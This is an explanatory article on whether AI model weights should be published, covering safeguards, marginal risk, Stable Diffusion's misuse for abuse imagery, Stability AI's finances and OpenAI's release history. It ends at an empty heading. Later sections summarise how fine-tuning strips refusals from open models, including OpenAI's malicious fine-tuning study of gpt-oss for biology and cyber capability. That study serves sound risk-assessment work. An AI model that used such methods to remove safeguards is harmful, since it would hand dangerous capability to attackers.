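# Whether open-weight AI should be allowed to reach AGI-level capability: the security dispute and the commercial pressures

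## What publishing a model's weights means, and why capability matters

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI release many of their models this way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights secret. The choice mattered less while models made frequent mistakes at most skilled work. By late 2026 the best models performed nearly as well as human experts at much of this work, and governments, companies and researchers disagreed about whether anyone should publish the weights of such a model. Much of the disagreement is about security, and some is about money, since a developer that gives its model away still has to pay for making it.

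### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The developer finds them by training the model, which means running enormous quantities of text through it and repeatedly making small changes to the numbers to improve the output. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists 235 billion parameters, as these numbers are also called, for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models from July 2025. The software that runs a model is simple by comparison and often public, so anyone who has the weights has most of what the developer paid for in training.

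Someone who downloads the file can run the model without an account with the developer, examine its inner workings, copy it and pass it on. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour or skills. Hardware limits which models they can run, since some open-weight models need specialised machines while others fit on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). People without the machines can pay a third-party host, a company that runs other developers' open-weight models and sells access. Hardware also becomes less of a limit over time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier, the highest general capability at a given time, within a year or less.

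A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps secret. Customers use it through the developer's own or licensed services, in an app or through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, but the fine-tuning runs on the developer's side of the interface and the customer never receives the resulting weights.

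Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, defines the term more narrowly for AI. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Hardly any developers meet the data requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none met it. The distinction matters to researchers, who cannot rebuild a model or check what went into it from the weights alone, but much less to someone bent on misuse, for whom the weights are enough.

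### What the developer gives up

To prevent misuse, developers train safeguards into a model, chiefly the refusal of harmful requests. They also monitor what users ask, filter inputs and outputs, and ban accounts. Monitoring, filters and bans require control over access, so developers can't apply them to a copy running on someone else's machine. Refusals remain part of the published model, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes them as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. One way is to fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of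 the GLM models.

If a closed model proves dangerous, its developer can see how people are using it, correct it for every user at once, cut off particular customers or withdraw it. The developer of a published model can do none of this. Websites that host the file can take it down, which stops many casual users, but copies survive on private disks and other sites. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. A company that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but it cannot undo publication.

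Closed models are less secure in practice than this contrast suggests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. Thieves could also steal closed weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, reported no confirmed case as of December 2025. But closed developers can still improve their safeguards. AISI tested two models released six months apart and found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to break their safeguards for certain harmful requests.

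### What users gain

The clearest benefit of open weights is privacy. A hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records or cabinet papers to a supplier. The model also works without an internet connection. Mozilla gives the example of a farmer in East Africa who points a phone at a cassava leaf and gets a diagnosis.

Anyone who builds a product or public service on a closed model depends on its developer, who can change the model, raise its price or retire it. If the weights are open, they can download a copy and keep it unchanged for as long as they want. Because downloaded copies persist, a dangerous release can't be undone either, and no rule can make releases reversible while fully preserving users' ability to keep their copies.

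Users of an open-weight model pay only for computing, and hosts compete on price. Prices are usually quoted per million tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarised a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. According to the summary, leading open models cost about a tenth as much as top closed ones in some uses. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was listed at $4.40 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50, and GLM-5.2 did better in a test of web-page design. Self-hosting reduces the saving. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27 per cent named infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle, and open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

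Researchers need weights for work they can't do through an API. One example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its safety research. With the weights, outsiders can test a developer's claims, repeat one another's experiments on a model that doesn't change, and rehearse attacks with the tools a real attacker would have. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can adapt a model to their own networks, and that speakers of languages with few speakers can train it on material that large companies would ignore. They say all of this spreads influence over AI beyond a few firms and countries.

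### AGI-level capability

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. For decisions about publication, it is useful to define AGI-level capability as the ability to match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, because anyone who downloads the model would obtain that ability. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), sets a higher bar, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard and score models from 0 to 100 per cent on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. The researcher François Chollet looks instead at how efficiently a system learns new skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all such definitions,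 arguing that human intelligence is not general either.

Security decisions cannot wait until people agree on whether a model is AGI, because a model may fall short of every definition and still be better than most professionals at breaking into computer networks. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both declared that AGI had arrived with the model GPT-6 Astra, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither gave a definition or a test. Two months later Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI as an AI that equals most human experts at the majority of intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be almost there, with gaps in many tasks.

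Capability matters because the usual argument for publishing a model's weights relies on assumptions about it. The argument is roughly that few people want to do serious harm, those who do can already find help in a search engine, and an assistant that makes mistakes won't turn a novice into an expert. These claims are reasonable for a weak model. But a model that does an expert's work can supply the skill a novice lacks, which makes it a different kind of help from a search engine. The small number of malicious people is then less reassuring, because each of them could do more.

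The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues repeat this conclusion without the condition, although their document is about the most capable models. Their practical advice is more careful. They say developers should set the capability levels that trigger concern lower for open-weight models, because monitoring and access controls won't reduce the risk after release.

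The benefits of publishing weights also grow with capability, so the risks alone don't settle the matter against publication. If three or four companies held the only AGI-level models, everyone else would depend on them more than any software customer depends on a supplier today. A hospital under cyberattack would want the strongest defensive model it could run itself. It is still unclear whether protection can keep pace with harm when nobody can reverse the release.

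### Marginal risk and capability lag

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. Suppose 1,000 people want to write a program that steals passwords, and 50 of them can do it with what is already available. A company publishes a new model, and now 55 can. The marginal risk is the extra five. If ten releases each add five, each increase looks minor, but the number of people who can write the program doubles to 100. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that marginal risks can accumulate in this way.

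The choice of baseline can change the answer. If a closed model could help all 1,000 but its safeguards block nearly all of them, an open-weight model of equal ability adds a lot of risk, even though its test scores are no higher. Few real measurements exist. In one AISI study, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with the internet alone. Those with the models had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible plan. This is a proper estimate of marginal risk, but only for written plans, which are some distance from a working experiment.

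Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Say a closed model released on 1 March solves 80 of 100 test problems, and the first open-weight model to solve 80 appears on 1 July. The lag is four months. If no better open-weight model has come out by 1 September, the best one available then matches the performance of a closed model released six months earlier, so the lag also depends on the measurement date.

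AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before the same abilities circulate without safeguards. But the lag corresponds only roughly to the time defenders have to prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes between the lag between release dates, the time a particular group needs to find a substitute for a withheld model, and the time it takes to carry out an attack or install a defence. A hospital that updates its software once a year gains little from a four-month lag.

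### Who pays for the training

Training is a large fixed cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers, has a small cost each time, mostly for computing hardware and electricity. A developer recovers its training costs only by charging more for inference than it spends on it. For example, a developer that spends $300 million on training and $1 on each million tokens it serves will break even after 150 trillion tokens if it charges $3 per million. If it publishes the weights, another company can offer the same model at $1.20 and still make money, because it didn't pay for the training. A developer that matches that price has to sell ten times as many tokens to break even.

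Keeping the weights secret only partly protects this margin. Anyone who can buy a model's answers can attempt distillation, which means training another model on those answers so that it cheaply acquires some of the first model's abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many in the industry believe that Chinese developers have relied on distillation, though several of those developers deny it. Cheap open-weight models also put pressure on the prices of closed ones, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that they will turn models into an interchangeable commodity. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because investors think less of a business whose main product is free.

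### The position in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the best publicly available model was Claude Fable 5.2, a closed American model, and the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scored them at 368 and 337 points on an index designed to keep the same scale over time. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which was two days old, was 177 days behind. Hugging Face put the lag for leading open models at two to five months, and Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months.

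Other measures give different pictures of the gap. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported a late-November ranking, based on users' blind votes, in which closed American models took the first ten places and the best Chinese model came 22nd. But only 39 points separated first from 22nd, which by the standard formula for such ratings means voters would prefer the leader about 56 times in 100. *how far behind are open models* uses private tests to argue that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it concedes that poor service from third-party hosts may have lowered the open models' scores. The lag may also be growing. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that tighter American controls on chips and stronger defences against distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

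## Stable Diffusion, 2022: early harm and a company that could not pay for openness

On 22 August 2022 the London start-up Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. OpenAI and Google already had such models, but OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 behind filters on its own servers. Google kept Imagen from the public because an audit of one of its training datasets had found pornography and racist slurs (O'Brien and Hadero, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, 2023). That dataset came from LAION, a German-founded nonprofit whose data Stability AI also used. The programmer Willison (2022) wrote that Stability AI "released the whole thing", so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run the model at home.

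The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allowed commercial use without a fee. It also prohibited certain uses, such as breaking the law or exploiting minors, and anyone who passed the model on had to pass on the licence too. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility". The download included a classifier that checked finished pictures and removed unwanted ones, but users could adjust its settings. The company could not see what people did with their copies, so it could enforce the licence only if it learned of misuse in some other way.

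Stable Diffusion was controversial before its public release. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported ethical objections to a model without DALL-E 2's filters, when only about a thousand researchers had access. But LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, told the Associated Press that AI would be safer and fairer if the whole public could benefit from it and a handful of companies did not control it. People now make much the same arguments about far more capable models. Stable Diffusion provided some evidence about how people misuse a model that nobody can supervise and whether its developer can earn enough to stay in business.

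### Abuse imagery and the training data

The best documented harm is the production of child sexual abuse imagery with modified copies of the model. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery and seeks its removal, saw its first AI-generated examples in spring 2023. For the IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), analysts counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. They assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,562 to be criminal under the British law on realistic images, and another 416 under the law on drawings and other non-photographic images. Together these were about 15 per cent of the images posted. The count shows that offenders had taken up the technology, but because the forum existed for sharing abuse material, it can't be used to estimate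 how common the practice was elsewhere.

The clearest link to Stable Diffusion comes from *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), by Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. The paper reports that models built on version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion were the most popular means of making child sexual abuse imagery in dark-web communities of offenders. In the communities Thorn sampled, realistic AI images stayed at around 1 per cent of abuse files from June 2023 to the updated count in 2024, but the share of AI images that looked like photographs rose from 66 to 82.8 per cent. Even a small number of such images does harm, because offenders make new pictures of real victims and investigators can lose time searching for a child who doesn't exist.

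IWF's comparison suggests that publication added risk beyond what closed models already posed. It judged that DALL-E and Midjourney, both closed generators, were highly effective at preventing this use because their developers controlled both the training data and the requests. The developer of an open model can filter only the training data, and other people can fine-tune the model to put back what was left out. IWF still declined to condemn companies that publish their models, calling the debate complex, with risks and benefits on both sides.

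Stability AI and its partners had trained Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the public web. Late in 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, searched the index for child abuse images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) checked it against databases of known images using hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files, including a kind that still matches after small changes to a picture. Similarity searches and automatic classifiers then found more suspected images. The researchers did not view the material themselves, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to the American clearing house for such cases, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed them where it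 could.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008. That is about one suspected image for every 1.8 million entries. It is unclear how much so few images affected the model. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, particularly where the same victim appeared repeatedly, but a model can also produce illegal images by combining things it learnt from legal ones. LAION (2023) replied that its datasets contained only links and that it had filtered them, but it took them offline. 404 Media later reported that a cleaned version was back.

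Thiel could do this work only because LAION had published its index. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it did not use LAION's data and had trained its models to refuse sexual requests involving minors, but outsiders had no comparable way to inspect the data it did use. The episode therefore partly supports open source AI in the strict sense, in which developers disclose their data. It supports open weights much less, since nobody could have found those links by studying the weights alone.

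### Why safer versions did not replace the early one

Stability AI excluded pornography from the training data of version 2.0, which it released in autumn 2022. IWF quotes a user of an abuse forum complaining that sexual images of any kind had become much harder to make with the new version. But the change did not affect version 1.5, which had come out in October 2022 and was already on private computers and in other companies' products. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero more than a year later. In late 2024 Thorn still described version 1.5 as the base model that offenders used most.

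Software companies usually get people to update by offering something better. But the people Stability AI most needed to reach wanted what the new version had lost, and the old version still worked.

It was also unclear who should have dealt with the old version. Stable Diffusion was a joint project of Stability AI, the American company Runway, researchers at LMU Munich and others. Runway published version 1.5, and Stability AI pointed out in 2023 that it had not released that version and hosted only filtered ones. So the company the public associated with the model did not control every release, even before outsiders began making their own.

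Some measures could still limit new downloads. Thiel urged legitimate websites to stop offering the older versions. Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff suggested hashing misused models so that websites could recognise and remove copies, as they already do with abuse images.

Stable Diffusion is a limited guide to AGI-level models because an image generator has one narrow ability. Producing an illegal picture is itself the crime, and the offender needs no further skill or equipment. Someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon still has laboratory work to do and many chances to fail, so the case may overstate how quickly a published ability leads to harm. It may also understate how bad the harm could be, since an image generator can't break into a hospital's network. But an unsafe version is hard to replace regardless of what the model can do.

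### Revenue of $11 million and costs of $153 million

Investors were enthusiastic about Stability AI at first, and it raised $101 million in 2022 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to The Decoder. It planned to earn money from its website DreamStudio, an API and contracts with large customers. But Stable Diffusion's licence let any other company sell access to the same model.

By October 2023 the company was close to running out of money, with less than $4 million in cash left. An internal forecast, which Forbes obtained and The Decoder summarised, put revenue for the year at $11 million and costs at $153 million, of which $99 million was for computing and $54 million for staff. Revenue would have covered only a ninth of the computing bill. Data Center Dynamics reported from the same forecast that the company had underpaid Amazon's cloud business by $1 million for July and did not plan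 to pay the $7 million due for August. It also owed Google and the cloud company CoreWeave about $1.6 million between them.

The founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024. Many executives and researchers had already left, including the core team behind Stable Diffusion. According to *Instability at Stability AI*, the company was spending $8 million a month at that time.

Mismanagement is a serious alternative to openness as an explanation for the company's troubles. According to The Decoder's summary of a Forbes report, current and former employees said that Mostaque had annoyed investors, failed to set priorities and missed large business opportunities. He had made unrealistic promises, such as customised models for whole countries, and negotiations with Samsung, Snap and Canva had failed. Lawsuits over training data were another burden, though closed developers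 face them too. The photo agency Getty Images sued in Britain and the United States. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected its remaining copyright claim but found some trademark infringement, because early versions of the model had reproduced Getty's watermark. Inc. Russia reported in August 2026 that Getty had permission to appeal and that the American case was continuing.

Better managers would probably have spent less and might have won one of those contracts. They would still have had to find $142 million in savings or new revenue to break even in 2023, while anyone could use the company's best-known product for free. But the accounts don't show how much business Stability AI lost to free copies, and a closed start-up that spent $14 for every dollar it earned would have run out of money too. The case is good evidence that popularity alone doesn't pay for an open model, but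 it offers little evidence that keeping the model closed would have saved the company.

The losses also do not mean that the money was wasted. A former employee told Forbes, as quoted by OSnews, that the company may not have profited from its models but "the broader ecosystem benefitted in a huge, huge way". When a good is free to copy, its value to the public can far exceed its cost while the producer collects almost none of that value, so somebody else has to fund the next one.

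Stability AI responded in part by changing its terms. Under the Community License it introduced in July 2024, companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue need a paid licence to use its newer models commercially. Copies of Stable Diffusion that people already had under the 2022 licence remained free, so the company's earlier models competed with the ones it wanted to charge for.

### The company and the misuse figures in 2025 and 2026

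Stability AI survived as a different kind of business. Stability AI (2026) announced in August that it had raised another $76 million, bringing the total raised under Prem Akkaraju, chief executive since June 2024, to $232 million. The new investors included Electronic Arts, Sony Music, Universal Music and Warner Music. The company still publishes some weights, including those of Stable Audio 3.0, a family of music models trained on licensed recordings, but it plans to spend the new money mainly on creative tools and professional services. The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Brand Studio for brand-consistent image generation* describes one such product, which companies use to make pictures in their own house style. It has a paid plan for large customers and sends some tasks to other developers' models when those are better suited. The funding shows that investors see a future in this business,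 but it doesn't show that the business is profitable, and it is weak evidence about whether any company can support itself by publishing general-purpose models.

The misuse figures have risen. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, of which 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The still images made up about 1 per cent of all the abuse images IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. In the first half of 2026, IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images, 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

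These totals depend on where analysts look. The 2023 study counted 2,562 realistic images on a single forum in one month, more than half as many as IWF counted in all of 2025. The totals also don't separate open models from closed ones, so they can't show how much of the increase is due to published weights.

Hosted services have also contributed to the problem. In January 2026 the social network X restricted its chatbot, Grok, after reports that users were telling it to sexualise pictures of women and children, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). X's control over access did not prevent the abuse, but it let the company respond afterwards. With published models, governments have to pursue the users instead. In 2023 British law did not prohibit models that offenders had adapted to make abuse imagery. The government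 has since made it a crime to adapt or distribute such models, and people who develop them face up to five years in prison.

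## OpenAI, from a promise of openness to closed flagship models and gpt-oss

Like Stability AI, OpenAI had to find money for work it had meant to share, but it chose differently. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders expected to publish most of their research. By 2023 it was selling access to GPT-4 without disclosing even the model's size. In August 2025 it published weights again, for two models weaker than its best. The company gave reasons for most of these steps, and a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk has since made many of the founders' private emails public, so readers can compare the public explanations with what the founders told one another.

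### The founding statement and the 2016 email

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December as a research company with no need to earn a financial return. The founders wrote that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world, but they did not promise to publish every model. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) quoted this wording the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also has it. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends at "possible". It is unclear who removed "safely" or why, since the word supports the company's later defence that it never promised unconditional openness.

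The founders had the same reservation in private. *OpenAI Email Archives* (Habryka, 2024) shows Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, proposing in June 2015 an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November he planned a bylaw requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI had no product at the time, so revenue can't explain these plans. But rivalry was already present: in his first email to Musk on the subject, Altman argued that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

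On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's rival AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Early copies of the email hid Hassabis's name, but it appears in the trial document reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered within the hour.

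Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly race ahead. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He argued that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

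Sutskever had added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in its public answer to Musk's lawsuit, it left out those words, which give a self-interested reason for openness. The founders were competing with Google for a small number of researchers and could not match its pay. Openness helped them hire, and Sutskever expected that advantage to matter less later.

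Greg Brockman, another founder, made the opposing case two months later in draft answers for a Wired fact-checker. He wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. His argument works if defenders can keep up with an attacker, whereas Sutskever was considering a hard takeoff, in which one actor pulls ahead before anyone can respond. But Brockman also wrote in the same draft that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

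### Billions of dollars for computing

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that AGI would take far more computing than they had planned. Sutskever told Musk that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, though he thought the total could stay below $10 billion, according to emails OpenAI later published. In total, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

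Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. He added that continuing to do research in the open might help Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, writing that Karpathy was "exactly right". So OpenAI's leaders had read a purely competitive argument against publishing by February 2018, though the emails don't show whether it persuaded them.

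Two months later Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI charter. It said the company expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing and did not mention competitors as a reason.

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019. Altman wrote in a draft announcement that the company would need many billions of dollars and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control. He also wrote that OpenAI would concentrate on new technology and leave commercial products for later, but its new investors could earn a return only if it eventually sold something.

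### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first withheld a language model on safety grounds less than a month before it announced the for-profit arm. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2, which had learnt to write coherent paragraphs by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company cited "concerns about malicious applications" and published only a much smaller version. Many researchers objected, and The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called on the company to release the rest.

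OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. According to MIT Technology Review, the first version was 8 per cent of the full size and the next about a quarter. A version about half the full size followed in August, and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters in November. Before then, selected research institutions studied the full model. In an August report summarised in *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI said that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles. The company had found no malicious use of the versions already released, and it knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model.

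OpenAI may have overestimated the danger, or the early versions may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Either way, the five replications limited what secrecy could achieve, since other groups needed only months to build the same model. OpenAI described the release as a test case for developers of more powerful models, but it did not repeat the procedure with its own next model.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 only through an API, and revenue had become one of its stated reasons for keeping weights secret. It said that selling access would pay for its research, that the model was too large for most people to run, and that controlling access would make it easier to respond to misuse.

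OpenAI went further in March 2023, when its *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of large models. OpenAI did not explain which reason applied to which detail. Knowing how many parameters a model has doesn't help someone who wants to use it for a crime, but knowing how OpenAI trained it might help a rival company a lot, so competition is the more natural explanation for much of the secrecy. But Sutskever argued in 2016 that the danger came from other people with enough hardware to build AI themselves. Anyone who accepts that argument also has a safety reason to keep training methods from competitors.

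### The lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its largest investor (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI cited the Sutskever email in response and argued that Musk had always understood that its mission did not require open-sourcing AGI.

The trial ended on 18 May 2026. A nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Under the verdict form, jurors who reached this finding did not have to consider whether OpenAI had broken its charitable obligations, according to a Chinese-language legal analysis on Mondaq (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, and it did not rule on openness.

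Musk announced that he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) noted that the antitrust part of the case remained open. According to the Mondaq analysis, by mid-August the judge had not issued the separate final judgment that Musk had requested so he could appeal immediately, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and the court had appointed a mediator.

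The emails are better evidence than anything either side has written since, because their writers were trying to persuade colleagues rather than a jury. But the parties selected them for their own purposes, and they leave out whatever the founders settled by phone or in person. They also contain little about the years after 2019, when OpenAI closed its models.

### gpt-oss

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing weights. He replied that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that this was not its highest priority.

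On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller one can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. On standard tests, the larger model came close to o4-mini, which OpenAI was then selling. OpenAI did not publish the training data, so the models are open-weight but not open source in the strict sense. OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-5, two days later as a closed model.

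The final training run for the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed $2 an hour, that cost about $4 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments, which is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The models' practical value was uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), saw no clear use for them other than distillation into Chinese models, but he acknowledged that many early users might have configured them badly.

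### The worst-case study

Developers had usually checked the safety of open-weight models by testing whether they refused harmful requests, but such tests are little help when anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore studied how dangerous gpt-oss could become in an attacker's hands. The researchers, all at OpenAI, fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They wanted to know how much this would raise the model's abilities, and whether the result would exceed what people could already get elsewhere.

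The researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

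They then trained a biology version on specialist questions, with access to a web browser. For the cybersecurity version, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text.

The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse. They did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so the study probably understates what an attacker could do with them.

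Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches the threshold for "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, that would suggest it was below High too.

Fine-tuning substantially improved the model's scores on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 once, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but on most tests another open-weight model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release. In further tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points above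 DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The model was weakest at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. For one test of this skill, biologists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and could not find online, then introduced errors. Twelve other experts also took the test, and every model scored below their 80th percentile of 36.4 per cent. The result matters because a novice following written instructions needs this kind of help when an experiment fails.

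Fine-tuning raised scores on professional-level cybersecurity challenges slightly, but within the margin of error, and they remained below o3's. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for weaknesses, but would probably expose an intruder on a live network. In five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to link several steps together, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

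OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. They said they might have underestimated the model because their training data was fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and they had not tried to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

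### What the outside reviewers criticised

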